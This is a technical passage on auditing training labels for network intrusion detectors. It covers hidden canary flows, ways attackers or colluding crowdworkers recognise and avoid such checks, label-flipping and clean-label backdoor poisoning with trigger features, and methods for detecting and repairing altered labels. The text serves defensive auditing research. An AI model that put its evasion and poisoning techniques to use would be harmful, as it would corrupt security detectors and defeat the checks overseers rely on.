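Hostile packets in the dataset also had a "time to live" (a counter that each router reduces by one) exactly 1 lower than that of other packets, probably because the attacks came from a different physical machine. An auditor who launches every canary from one test machine risks giving them away through a shared address and a shared counter value.

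Timing can be just as revealing. Garcia Cordero and colleagues mention synthetic port scans in which every reply came after the same delay. They also warn about traffic that is too clean, since real networks produce damaged and repeated packets. Some of these details disappear when software summarises packets as flows, so the auditor should look for giveaways in every form of the data the attacker can read.

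Replaying attacks from a public benchmark is riskier still, because the attacker can download the same files. Flood and colleagues found that all the denial-of-service attacks in the CICIDS2017 benchmark requested the same web page. The server's replies totalled about 11,595 bytes in 97% of those flows, and in no benign flow. In the UNSW-NB15 benchmark, the protocol and time-to-live values alone separate attacks from benign traffic with 98% accuracy.

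Private recordings are safer unless the auditor replays them repeatedly. Bao, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2023) point out in *IoTFlowGenerator* that an attacker who watches a network for long enough can easily spot replayed traffic.

Generating new flows with a model avoids exact copies, but attacks seem harder to generate than ordinary traffic. *Generative AI for Encrypted Traffic Analysis* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on synthetic traffic reached 93.1% accuracy on real traffic, but that the synthetic attacks did not capture the full complexity of real ones. High accuracy on this kind of test is also weak evidence that canaries would stay hidden, because synthetic traffic can be good training data and still be easy to recognise as synthetic.

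### Measuring how recognisable they are

A better test is for the auditor to look for the canaries as an attacker would. The auditor trains a classifier on some canaries and some real flows of the same kind, then measures how well it separates new ones. *TrafficGPT* (2024) reports such a test with 1,000 generated flows and 1,000 real ones. The classifier's average F1 score was about 0.66, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing.

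Bao and colleagues ran a similar test on imitation traffic from 18 smart-home devices, such as cameras and light switches. A classifier that had already seen labelled examples of the fakes told them from real traffic with 57.5% to 76.8% accuracy, depending on the device. Its accuracy against an older generator was 82% to 100%. None of this was attack traffic, so canaries in an intrusion audit could be easier or harder to detect.

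An accuracy of 76.8% doesn't mean that q is 0.768, because the attacker also mistakes some real flows for canaries and spares them. An attacker who tossed a coin would spare half of the canaries and half of the real flows, so canaries would still be altered as often as real flows. Suppose a classifier is right about 76.8% of both the canaries and the 10,000 real attacks, and the attacker relabels 1,000 of the flows that it judges real. The changes to real attacks then fall on the 7,680 it classifies correctly, a rate of 13%. A canary has a 23.2% chance of passing as real and then a 13% chance of being altered, or about 3% overall. The auditor therefore needs 98 canaries instead of 29. At an accuracy of 57.5%, 40 are enough.

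A careful attacker could do better by choosing the flows that the classifier rates as most certainly real, since relabeling 1,000 of 10,000 attacks takes only a tenth of them. The auditor can anticipate this by ranking canaries and real attacks together by the same rating and counting how many canaries fall in the top tenth. If about 10% of the canaries do, they are well hidden, but if only 2% do, the auditor needs 149 canaries.

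Airport X-ray machines can show screeners artificial images of weapons during routine work, which raises a comparable problem. *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) describes a test of whether those images are realistic, which compares how well screeners detect artificial and real threats. An auditor could likewise compare how often the label source is right about canaries and about confirmed attacks. If it gets nearly all the canaries right but misses many real attacks of the same type, the canaries are too easy.

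### How crowdworkers could find hidden test questions

Canaries can be identified even when each one looks real. Companies that pay online workers to label data often mix in "gold questions", whose answers they already know, and reject workers who get too many wrong. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) showed how cooperating workers could identify these questions.

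The attack identifies gold questions by how often they repeat. Gold questions are expensive to write, so a company has few of them and shows each one to many workers, while only a few workers see each ordinary question. A plug-in in each worker's browser turns every question into a short fingerprint and sends it to a shared server. The server counts how often each fingerprint appears, separates the counts into a frequent and a less frequent group, and warns workers about the questions that probably belong to the frequent group.

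Checco and colleagues simulated the attack on the records of two real jobs, in which workers had classified sentences from political texts.

| | First job | Second job |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 336 | 230 |
| Answers | 29,594 | 76,183 |
| Different questions | 2,700 | 13,371 |
| Share of gold questions | 12.4% | 4.3% |
| Workers per ordinary question | 10 | 5 |

In the first job, the gold questions had the same design as the others, so only repetition could expose them. The simulated workers spent time only on questions the plug-in flagged, and they guessed on any gold question it missed. Their average accuracy on gold questions still stayed above the 70% they needed to keep working. In the second job, they saved about half their time and lost 4% in accuracy. In versions of the first job with fewer gold questions or fewer answers to each ordinary question, they eventually needed only a fifth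 of the original time.

These results assume that every worker takes part. Checco and colleagues estimate that the time saved would be negligible if only a tenth did. They also tested the warnings in an experiment with 244 real workers. Those who got accurate warnings spent longer on the gold questions and answered the other questions no worse, but someone who wants to corrupt the labels would have no reason to answer those other questions carefully.

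Choosing gold questions at random, as the simulated company did, offered little protection. When Checco and colleagues instead had it always show the gold question that workers had seen least, the workers' accuracy changed by less than 2.5%, which was not statistically significant.

A larger set of gold questions worked better, because each one appeared less often. But raising their share from 4.4% to 12.4% would have added an estimated 54% to the cost of the job.

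Generating questions from a template doesn't solve the problem either. Similar questions have similar fingerprints, so the server can group arithmetic problems that differ only in their numbers. Checco and colleagues say the generated questions should ideally always be different and have clearly different fingerprints. They propose this without testing it, and they expect it to make a job more expensive to set up.

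### Reuse, rotation and removal

An auditor should therefore read back each canary only once and stage new ones for the next training run. At 58 canaries a month, that makes 696 a year. Each supplier should also get different canaries, because two suppliers who compared their data would quickly notice flows that both had received.

The auditor should vary the tools, targets, timing and number of attempts across canaries. Changing only the addresses on the same recorded attack is not enough, for the same reason that templates fail. Variation matters even more after an alarm, because once the auditor reports an altered canary, the people involved know what one looks like and can use it to search for others, as the classifier did in the test by Bao and colleagues.

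It is safer to leave a retired canary in the store until it expires like the flows around it than to delete it early. Operators keep many old flows for later updates, so an attacker with copies of the store from two different months could see which flows had been deleted.

A canary that is a real attack with the right label can stay in the training file because it is a useful training example. It is better to take out a synthetic attack, since it may carry an odd counter value or a fixed delay that the model could learn as a sign of an attack. Canaries that stay in can also help to test the trained model.

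Anyone who can compare the training file with the store could identify the canaries the auditor removed. The auditor should therefore remove them on a system under the auditor's control and keep the finished file out of reach of the people under test. The training program should receive the file's hash so that it can reject a file edited after the check.

### False alerts

Attack canaries on a live network will set off alarms. Analysts who don't know about the canaries may spend hours investigating them or disconnect a server that customers need. The attacks should be harmless, such as password guesses for an account that doesn't exist. Somebody who has no part in the labelling should know about them and have the authority to stop a long or disruptive response.

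*Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes messages that airport screeners see when they detect an artificial image, miss one, or raise an alarm when the machine has not shown one. Immediate messages would save security analysts a lot of work too, but they would also reveal the canaries to people who may be able to change labels. A compromise is to tell analysts after reading the labels back and then retire those canaries. Injecting the attacks into a recording avoids live alerts, though analysts who label the recording may still spend time on the injected attacks.

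### Attackers who never touch the canaries

An attacker can avoid the canaries without recognising them, by using a type of attack they don't include. As with any list of known attacks, a clean result covers only the types on the list.

Spreading canaries across attack types helps the auditor detect relabelling confined to one type. Suppose the 10,000 attacks in the running example belong to ten types of 1,000 each, and the attacker relabels every attack of one type. One canary of each type, ten in total, would be certain to expose this, provided the attacker recognised none of them. If the attacker relabelled only half of the flows of that type, the auditor would need five canaries of each type, 50 in total, for a 97% chance of detection. If the attacker relabelled a tenth of them, the auditor would need 29 of each type, 290 in total, for a 95% chance.

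An attacker who wants the model to ignore their own intrusion has reason to relabel only flows to or from their own machines. The auditor doesn't know those addresses and can't stage traffic from them, so the attacker would leave even perfectly realistic canaries untouched. Only checks that include the attacker's flows can find these changes. Random sampling includes them, but it takes at least 2,990 reviews in the running example.

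## Testing the retrained model on flows with known labels

Random sampling works only if the auditor can read the labels. A company that buys a trained detector rarely gets the training data, though it may get a description of it. In federated training, several organisations build one model together. Each trains on its own traffic and sends only its trained model, or changes to a shared one, to a central server, so nobody else sees its labels.

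The auditor can still test what the model has learned by running the old and new models on the same verified flows and comparing their predictions. These flows have to stay out of the training data and hidden from the trainer, who could otherwise make the model do well only on them.

### Comparing the models flow by flow

Suppose the auditor has 500 verified attack flows. The old model detects 480 of them and the new one 455.

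| | New model detects | New model misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old model detects | 450 | 30 |
| Old model misses | 5 | 15 |

McNemar's test looks only at the 35 flows on which the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With b newly missed flows and c newly caught ones, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (30 − 5)² / (30 + 5) = 17.9

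For equally good models, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and 17.9 about once in 42,000 comparisons. The new model is almost certainly worse at detecting attacks like these. When the models disagree on only a few flows, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly. Five newly missed flows and no newly caught ones would have a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%.

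The pairing matters because the detection totals don't show how much the models disagree. A less reliable pair of models might also have totals that differ by 25 flows, but with 130 flows newly missed and 105 newly caught. The statistic would then be 2.7, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

The number of attack flows the auditor needs depends on the share of flows on which the models disagree (D) and the net loss in detection (L):

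n = ((z_α × √D + z_β × √(D − L²)) / L)²

In the example, D is 7% and L is 5%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the loss, the auditor needs about 300 flows. If the retrained model newly missed only 2% of attacks and newly caught 1%, the auditor would need about 3,240 flows.

The calculation assumes the flows are independent. If all 30 newly missed flows came from one password-guessing session, they would be closer to one piece of evidence than to 30.

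### Damage matters, not the poisoning rate

Testing the retrained model on flows with known labels reveals altered training labels only if they changed the model's predictions on those flows, whereas checking a random sample of the training labels reveals altered ones in proportion to how many there are.

If the attacker in the running example had relabelled every SSH attack in the training set, 1,000 flows in all, the new model would probably learn to ignore password guessing. About 50 of the 500 reference flows would be SSH attacks, and if the old model caught them all and the new one missed them all, the statistic would be 50. If the attacker had instead picked the 1,000 flows at random from every type of attack, nine in ten examples of each type would still have the right label, and the model might detect attacks as well as before. In that case the test would find nothing, even though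 the poisoning rate is the same.

The change can be abrupt, as it was for the quantum classifier that Ajmal and colleagues trained. On 500 reference attacks, the classifier would have newly missed no flows with 10% of attack labels flipped, but about 190 with 15% flipped.

Both this test and the canaries can miss an attacker who relabels only traffic from their own machines, because the model may still detect every attack in the reference set.

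### Other reasons why a new model may be worse

A high McNemar statistic shows that two particular models differ. It doesn't show that anyone tampered with the labels, because changes in the traffic and chance in training can also make models differ.

Testing both models on the same reference flows prevents changes in the test traffic from distorting the comparison, but the training traffic has still changed. If the latest training set contains few examples of an old attack, the model may have forgotten it, as happened when Ariffin and colleagues trained only on new classes. The auditor should ask how many flows of each type went into training. Forgetting is a plausible explanation if a newly missed attack has become rare on the network, but a poor one if the company's own servers still log it every day.

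If the trainer cooperates, a controlled comparison gives better evidence. The trainer builds the new model twice with the same settings, once with a suspect supplier's flows and once without. If the loss appears only when the flows are included, either their labels or the traffic itself caused it. Training a third time on the same flows with labels from an independent source would help to tell which.

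Results depend partly on chance because training usually starts from random values and processes the data in random order. Even fixing both may not produce identical models. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that small hardware effects give every training run slightly different final weights.

To measure random variation between training runs, the trainer can build 19 more models from the old data, changing only the random seed. The auditor compares each with the old model on the reference flows and records the net loss. If the new data made no difference, the new model would have at most a 1 in 20 chance of a greater net loss than all 19. If a vendor won't do this, the changes between its earlier releases give a rough idea of normal variation.

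The old model may be compromised too. If someone has been altering labels for a year, two successive models may miss the same attacks, and those flows don't count in McNemar's test. The auditor should also count all the attacks each model misses.

### What label flipping did to intrusion detectors

Experiments on intrusion detectors confirm that the share of flipped labels poorly predicts how much the model is damaged, though some of these experiments need careful interpretation.

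Mohammadian, Lashkari and Ghorbani (2023), in *Evaluating Label Flipping Attack in Deep Learning-Based NIDS*, trained a neural network with two hidden layers on CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor, using 76 features to classify each flow as benign or as a specific type of attack. They flipped between 10% and 70% of the labels, choosing flows at random within each class and giving each one any other label, and ran every setting ten times. On CICIDS2017, average accuracy fell from 98.06% with no flips to about 88% with 10% of labels flipped and 29.25% with 70%.

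These figures probably overstate how much the flipped labels harmed the model. At every step, accuracy is close to 98% multiplied by the share of labels left unflipped. With 40% flipped, that predicts 58.8%, and the measured average was 58.5%. A model that still recognised nearly every flow would score this way if the test labels had been flipped at the same rate. Even with 70% of labels flipped, a model could still learn to recognise benign traffic, because the wrong labels would be spread over 14 types of attack and "benign" would remain the most common label. The paper describes flipping only the training labels, so the flipping of test labels is inferred from the scores.

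Altered test labels can also hide damage. If the attacker has relabelled the same attacks as benign in both the training and test sets, a model that learned to miss them will get a high score.

Butt, Hussien and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting the Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks in Blockchain-Enabled Supply Chain Networks*, compared two ways of choosing which labels to flip. They trained four common classifiers on KDDCUP'99, an old benchmark of simulated traffic. They flipped either 20% of the labels at random or the labels of flows near the decision boundary, where a classifier's predictions are least certain.

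| Classifier | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 20% random flips | Accuracy, flips near the boundary | Attacks detected, no flips | Attacks detected, flips near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 85.8% | 87.0% | 54.9% | 82.1% | 95.4% |
| Support vector classifier | 84.7% | 84.8% | 56.9% | 75.9% | 100% |
| Random forest | 82.5% | 80.9% | 82.9% | 71.3% | 71.7% |
| XGBoost | 82.9% | 86.2% | 84.0% | 72.0% | 73.8% |

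In Butt and colleagues' figures, randomly flipping labels slightly raised the accuracy of three of the four models, although they write that it significantly reduced the performance of all of them. Flipping labels near the decision boundary ruined two of the classifiers and barely affected the other two.

The reference set also needs benign flows, as the last two columns show. The poisoned support vector classifier detected every attack because it classified every flow as an attack. On a reference set containing only attacks, it would have looked like a great improvement. The auditor should run McNemar's test separately on benign flows, where each new error is a false alarm.

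### Testing each participant in federated training

Damage that is obvious in one participant's model can be hard to see in the federated model. *BRFID* simulates three participants who each train a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer. The server pools all the trees. One participant flips a random share of its labels, both from benign to attack and from attack to benign. The server then tests the pooled model and that participant's own model on the same held-out flows from CICIDS2017.

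| Labels flipped by one participant | Accuracy of the pooled model | Accuracy of that participant's model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 99.94% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 99.96% | 84.33% |

The two honest participants supply two-thirds of the trees and outvote the third, so the pooled model stays accurate. The server can still identify the dishonest participant by testing each contribution before combining them. *BRFID* estimates that this would start to work when about 40% of labels are flipped, since flipping 20% lowers accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points.

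The results come from a single simulation, and the protection depends on voting. Many federated systems instead average neural network weights, which would let one participant's bad labels affect the shared model directly. *BRFID* predicts measurable damage in that case but leaves testing this to future work.

Studies of other federated detectors differ on how much harm label flipping does. Nowroozi (2025), in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, found that it did not significantly affect the server's accuracy. *WeiDetect* (2025), which poisoned 10% to 50% of the samples at each compromised participant, reports severe losses. Differences in training settings and datasets probably explain these conflicting results. In a systematic comparison, *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*, Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2025) found that the effects ranged from severe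 to highly mitigated, depending on both factors.

*WeiDetect* reports both an overall score and how many flows of the targeted class the model still recognises. The second measure is better for an auditor, since an attacker may want to hide only one type of attack.

It also helps to measure how often a clean model makes the mistake in question. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) did this with images instead of traffic, in an experiment where attackers relabelled circles as donuts. Without any attack, the model called three of 500 circle images donuts, or 0.6%. Relabelling had little effect on this rate until it covered most of the circles in the training data, which suggests that a model trained on several honest sources can tolerate many flipped labels in one class.

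An honest participant may also do badly on the shared test because its network carries different traffic. *AntiFLipper* (2025) allows for this by comparing the accuracy each participant reports with the accuracy expected from its mix of labels. A result well below the expected accuracy is suspicious. The method works less well when attackers lie about their accuracy and the participants' label mixes are very different. A server with its own reference flows doesn't have to rely on participants' reports.

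### Backdoors that ordinary tests miss

Poisoning a model with a backdoor changes its predictions little on reference flows that lack the trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor. This is true however many of these flows the auditor tests.

Spelter and colleagues demonstrated this with a neural network trained on the 2018 successor to CICIDS2017. As triggers, they used chosen values of flow features such as the duration or the total time between packets. Poisoning 0.001% of the training data, equivalent to ten flows in the running example, was enough to plant some of these backdoors. Accuracy on ordinary flows stayed at about 97%.

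The lowest poisoning rate worked better for some attacks than for others. In one set of results for brute-force attacks, only 28% of the flows with the trigger passed as benign at a poisoning rate of 0.001%. The share rose to 79% at 0.002% and 100% at 0.005%, a rate that would mean 50 poisoned flows in the running example. Triggers based on timing generally needed less poisoned data than those based on packet rates, although two packet-rate features together worked well even at very low poisoning rates.

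To find such a backdoor, Spelter and colleagues look for features that influence the suspect model more than they should. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a baseline model with the same design to reproduce normal behaviour, using a small set of trusted data. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's behaviour.
2. Take flows that the suspect model classifies as attacks and change one feature at a time. Add an amount to it, replace it with a fixed value, or replace it with values from benign flows.
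3. Record the smallest change that makes enough of the attacks pass as benign, for example 80%, and the highest share that any of the changes achieves.
4. Repeat the search on the baseline model and rank the features by how much the two models differ on these measures.

The baseline is necessary because even a clean detector is very sensitive to some features. When Spelter and colleagues poisoned the rate of return packets, 20 other features needed a smaller change to fool the model. Once they compared the results with the baseline, the poisoned feature ranked first, with a score of 0.986. Flow duration also ranked first when it contained the trigger, scoring 1.070 against 0.667 for the next feature.

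A trigger in the total time between return packets ranked second, at 0.889, behind a feature with no trigger, at 0.914. An auditor should therefore investigate several of the top-ranked features.

The score alone also can't show whether there is a backdoor. The method divides each difference by the largest difference across all features, so the feature with the largest difference always scores at least 0.667, even if both models are clean and differ only by chance. To learn how much clean models normally differ from the baseline, the auditor would have to compare several of them with it, using the unscaled differences.

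Spelter and colleagues tested one dataset and one type of neural network, and concentrated on common attacks. They ranked triggers in a single feature, although their experiments show that triggers combining two features can be more effective. A search that changes one feature at a time could miss a trigger that works only when both are present.

Removing the neurons that responded most to the trigger and then training the model further on clean data reduced the backdoor's success to between 1% and 3% in four of five cases. In the fifth, where the original backdoor had just reached 100%, 26% of the triggered attacks still passed.

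### Poisoning with correct labels

An attacker can plant a backdoor without changing a label. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who can add traffic to the network but has no control over the labels. Its classifiers combine the connections that a machine makes to a port within 30 seconds into a single example.

The attacker works out which features most influence the classifier by querying it or training a simple substitute. The attacker then searches malicious traffic for a short series of connections that gives those features unusually high values. Software the attacker controls makes the same connections during otherwise benign activity. These examples enter the training set labeled "benign", so the model learns to associate the pattern with harmless traffic. Later, the attacker adds the pattern to real botnet traffic so that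 it passes as benign.

In tests on traffic from the Neris botnet, poisoning 0.1% of the training examples let up to 70% of the triggered attacks past one type of classifier. Poisoning 1% let up to 95% past. The F1 score on clean data changed by less than 0.037 on average. Each result is an average over five training runs.

The extra connections are harmless by themselves, so reviewers would confirm the label "benign", the hashes would match and every canary would be intact.

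Some defences retrain the model on clean data to make it forget the trigger, but they can require a lot of clean data. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, tested one called Selective Amnesia on the same botnet task. A clean set equal to 1% of the training data did not stop the attack. With 5%, the attack's success rate fell from about 65% to 30%, and 10% still did not stop it completely. In the running example, 5% would be 50,000 flows, and verifying them at 20 minutes each would take one person more than eight years.

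Their own defence needs no verified data. It assumes that the poisoned examples are a small part of the benign traffic and resemble one another, since they all carry the trigger:

1. Find the few features that matter most for classification, four in the case of network traffic.
2. Group the examples labelled benign by how similar they are in these features.
3. Train a model on the largest group and all the examples labelled malicious.
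4. Measure how badly this model predicts the labels of each remaining group.
5. Add the 5% of groups that it predicts best, retrain, and repeat until 80% of the groups are in.
6. Discard the rest, or replace their most important features with values from the accepted examples.

Discarding the remaining groups cut the attack's success rate to between 0% and 6.45%. It also removed unusual but harmless traffic, and average F1 scores ranged from 86% to 97%. Replacing the features kept the F1 score between 91% and 95% on one type of classifier, but up to 11% of the triggered attacks still succeeded.

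The defence works less well against a stealthier version of the attack, in which the attacker generates connections that look more like the surrounding traffic, and more of the poisoned examples end up in the accepted groups. It also assumes that the largest benign group is clean and that the malicious examples contain no triggers. It needs the training data, so a company that bought a finished model would have to ask the vendor to run the defence.

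### Reading a canary's label from the model

An auditor who can add flows to the training data but can't read the labels back may be able to tell whether the labels were changed by testing the retrained model on those flows. This works only for unusual canaries. If the auditor plants an ordinary password-guessing attack, the model will probably classify it as an attack even if someone has relabelled it as benign, because the training data contains thousands of similar attacks.

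When a flow has a combination of features that appears nowhere else, its label is almost the only training evidence for how to classify it. If the model memorises that flow, its prediction shows which label the flow had in training. This requires a model with enough capacity to memorise single examples and a training process that doesn't suppress memorisation. For example, a small decision tree with at least 50 flows in each leaf can't learn a separate prediction for one flow.

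*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses only the canaries whose false label the trained model repeats. A label audit can't discard the others, because an unexpected answer may mean either that someone changed the label or that the model never memorised it. The auditor must first measure how often the model memorises such flows, by training similar models on canaries with intact labels.

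The model will also get some answers right by luck. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023) recommends comparing results from several canaries with random guessing. Suppose the auditor supplies 20 unusual flows and labels each by coin toss. A model that never saw those labels would match about ten of them, and the chance of matching 15 or more is about 2%. So 15 matches would be good evidence that most of the labels reached the model. About half of these labels will be wrong, so the auditor should use few such canaries.

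An auditor can learn more from the model's confidence than from its final answer alone. Choi and colleagues measure memorisation by comparing the model's loss (its prediction error) on one training example with its average loss on examples it has not seen. In their experiments with language models, the difference was largest just after the model trained on the example, then shrank. A copy the vendor saved partway through training may therefore show a canary's label more clearly than the finished model.

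The more unusual a canary is, the more likely the model is to memorise it, but the more easily an attacker can recognise it and leave it alone. A clean result from unusual canaries is therefore good evidence against accidental errors or indiscriminate tampering, but weak evidence against tampering by someone who was looking for canaries.

### Proving which data produced the model

Choi and colleagues ask how a developer could prove which dataset produced a model. The developer hands over the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier then checks whether each saved copy has memorised the data the developer says it was just trained on. In the main experiments, on a language model with 124 million parameters, testing 1% of the data was enough to expose several kinds of false record. The tests used about 1.3% as much compute as the training.

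They also make it hard to invent a matching dataset afterwards. The developer has to compute the random seed from hashes of the training data, and the seed sets the model's starting values and the order of the examples. Changing one label would change the seed, so the order would no longer match the saved copies. The method can handle a model that developers retrain in batches, with a new seed for each batch, but it doesn't suit one that learns continuously, because nobody knows the data in advance.

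The tests alone are not sensitive enough to find a few altered records. Choi and colleagues say that an efficient check will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs in only a few examples, and that their own check can't yet detect inserted backdoors.

In Proof-of-Learning, an earlier method, the verifier repeats selected parts of the training and compares the results with the developer's log. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that later researchers found ways to forge such logs with less work than honest training takes. Testing only the finished model isn't a safe alternative, since *OVIG* (2026) warns that some departures from the agreed training don't show up in the tests.

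Cryptographic proofs give stronger guarantees. *ZKBoost* (2026) lets a developer prove that an XGBoost model was trained on a particular dataset without revealing either. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that prevents anyone from changing the data later without being detected. According to *OVIG*, such proofs require too much computation for routine training of large models, but XGBoost models are much smaller, and many intrusion detectors use them. *Training Witnesses* (2026) also aims to prove that a developer did not use certain data, which would help a customer who has told a vendor to drop a dishonest supplier.

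None of this shows that the labels were right. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), which proves honest training in a similar way, states that its method does not protect against poisoned data. Such a proof helps a label audit if the developer also lets the auditor check a random sample from the committed file. The sample then comes from the data that trained the model, so the developer can't show the auditor a cleaner copy.

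For many intrusion detectors, a simpler option is for a trusted third party to train the model again from the committed file and compare the result with the vendor's. This would be far too expensive for a large language model, but Severi and colleagues (2024) point out that security models tend to be small and cheap to retrain. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes how to handle small hardware differences between runs. The original trainer records how it rounded intermediate results, and the auditor follows that record, so that honest training gives both exactly the same weights.

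## Finding and repairing the changed labels after an alarm

Suppose reviewers check 2,990 random flows from the running example and find three attacks labelled "benign". That justifies an alarm, but the auditor has seen only three of the 1,000 altered labels. Three mismatches are also compatible with anything from about 200 to 2,900 altered labels in the whole set. The rest of the work has eight steps:

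1. Stop retraining.
2. Copy the evidence.
3. Narrow the search by label source and date.
4. Score the remaining labels by how suspicious they look.
5. Review the most suspicious flows.
6. Restore the right labels, and delete flows that nobody can settle.
7. Retrain the model and test it.
8. Audit the repaired set with a fresh random sample.

### Securing the evidence and narrowing the search

The first step is to stop retraining, because some systems start it automatically and each run can train the model on the wrong labels again. Meanwhile, the organisation can go back to the last model trained before the suspected tampering.

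The auditor then copies the label store, the training file, the assembly script, the change ledger and the access logs, and saves any packet captures that are about to expire. Nobody should correct the three labels before these copies exist, because a correction overwrites evidence and alerts whoever made the change. If the organisation has protected first records, comparing all of them with the current labels will show every label changed since recording. The search described below is for labels that were already wrong when they arrived.

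Even three mismatches can narrow that search. Suppose ten suppliers each provided 100,000 flows, and all three mismatches came from the same supplier. If the altered labels were spread evenly, this would happen once in 100 times. If that supplier's flows contain all 1,000 altered labels, the poisoning rate among them is 1%, and if the attacker was active for only one week in ten, the rate for that week is 10%. But reviewing all 10,000 of that week's flows would take over 3,300 hours, so the auditor needs a way to decide which to check first. The auditor also can't rule out the other suppliers based on three flows.

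### Three ways to score a label

The simplest way to score the remaining flows is to train a classifier only on the verified flows in the trusted reference subset. The auditor uses it to estimate the probability that each remaining flow is an attack, then sorts the flows labelled "benign" by that probability. No suspect label influences the result, although a few poisoned entries in the subset could. A random subset of 1,000 flows includes only about ten attacks, so the auditor should add verified attacks from server logs or staged traffic. This is fine here because training requires examples rather than an unbiased sample.

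The nearest-neighbour test uses the suspect labels themselves. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) describes an early version. It gives each training example the most common label among the k most similar examples, provided that label's share reaches a threshold set between 50% and 100%. In tests on tumour data, handwritten digits and spam, flipping 20% of the labels raised a simple classifier's error to between 2.8 and 6 times its original level. Relabelling brought the error back to about its original level, but slightly increased it when there had been no attack.

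The test works if most neighbours still have the right label. If the attacker relabelled a tenth of the password-guessing flows, a typical altered flow would have nine correctly labelled neighbours out of ten. But if the attacker relabelled all of them, the neighbours would have the same wrong label and the test would miss the change. Taheri, Javidan and colleagues (2019) also objected, in *On Defending Against Label Flipping Attacks on Malware Detection Systems*, that the method fails where malware and harmless apps look alike.

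*An Effective Approach to Detect Label Noise* (Abrishami, 2022), a master's thesis from the University of New Brunswick, measured such failures on network traffic. Abrishami flipped labels at random in 20,000 flows, of which only 477 were benign, and applied the neighbour test. In an average run, the test wrongly changed about 380 genuine attacks to "benign", which is what an attacker would want. It is safer to use the share of disagreeing neighbours only to rank flows for review.

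Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed from earlier methods, compares each label with the prediction of a model that has not seen it:

1. Split the training set into four parts and train four models, each on three of the parts.
2. Use each model to predict the part it did not train on.
3. For each label, average the probability that the models assign to it among the flows that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
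4. Count a flow labelled "benign" as a suspected attack if its probability of being an attack reaches the threshold for attacks.
5. Rank the suspects by how much more likely the other label is than the recorded one.

If the threshold is 0.85 for attacks and 0.99 for benign flows, a flow labelled "benign" is a suspect when the model's estimate of the probability that it is an attack is 0.90. An estimate of 0.60 would not make it a suspect, even though that is above one half. Separate thresholds help when one label is much rarer than the other, as in the running example.

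Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, but a targeted attacker's changes need not fit that assumption. If an attacker relabelled every password-guessing flow, each of the four models would train on three-quarters of the wrong labels, and its predictions would match the wrong labels in the remaining quarter.

### Why the suspect model is a poor judge

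The organisation could try to find the changed labels by examining the model it has already trained on them. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested this approach on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, using FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels. With 1,500 labels (3%) flipped, the trained model classified 99.7% of truck images as deer when they carried the trigger, a faint wave pattern that appeared in none of the training images.

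They then ran one neighbour test on several sets of features, the numbers that a network computes from an image before it chooses a class. The test scored each image by how many of its 20 nearest neighbours had a different label. These are the results for an attack that makes the model mistake dogs for cats:

| Source of the features | AUROC of the neighbour test |
|---|---|
| Model trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
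| DINOv2, a public image model that never saw these labels | 0.967 |
| Same type of model as in the first row, trained on clean labels | 0.995 |

AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen altered label gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen intact one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a test had an AUROC of 0.967 on the flows labelled "benign" in the running example, an average of about 33,000 intact flows would rank above each altered one. The average would be about 5,000 at an AUROC of 0.995 and about 450,000 at 0.546.

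The suspect model does badly because it has learned the labels it is supposed to check. To fit a dog labelled "cat", it adjusts its features until that dog lies among the cats, so the dog's neighbours have the same label. The model trained on clean labels shows that this type of network can produce good features for the task, but it is only a control, because an auditor with clean labels wouldn't need the test.

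Using the suspect model's loss on each label worked better, but still poorly, with an AUROC of 0.757. To remove 90% of the altered labels this way, Dey and Islam would also have had to delete 29,393 correctly labelled images.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, show that wrong labels become harder to detect as training continues. About 39% of the labels in one of their image sets were wrong. After two passes through the data, the model's predictions disagreed with 39.5% of the labels, but after 40 passes they disagreed with only 0.6%, because the model had memorised nearly all the errors. A copy of the model saved early in training is therefore much better for finding wrong labels than the finished one.

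If only the finished model is available, Li and colleagues' own method can recover some of the evidence. It uses each example's gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model's parameters. As the model fits a wrong label, the gradient shrinks, but the pattern of parameters it would change still resembles that of the true class. The method replaces each example's label with the most similar other label and flags the example if the pattern then fits better. On the same set, its AUROC was 0.965, compared with 0.757 for the loss. Its average AUROC in nine tests on text was only 0.723, and Li and colleagues did not test it on network traffic.

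### Better detection, worse models

Dey and Islam also retrained the model after each clean-up. For the attack on dogs, they ran every method on the DINOv2 features and deleted the 2,728 images that the method ranked most suspicious. Attack success is the share of dog images with the trigger that the retrained model classifies as cats.

| Scoring method | AUROC | Average precision | Attack success after retraining |
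|---|---|---|---|
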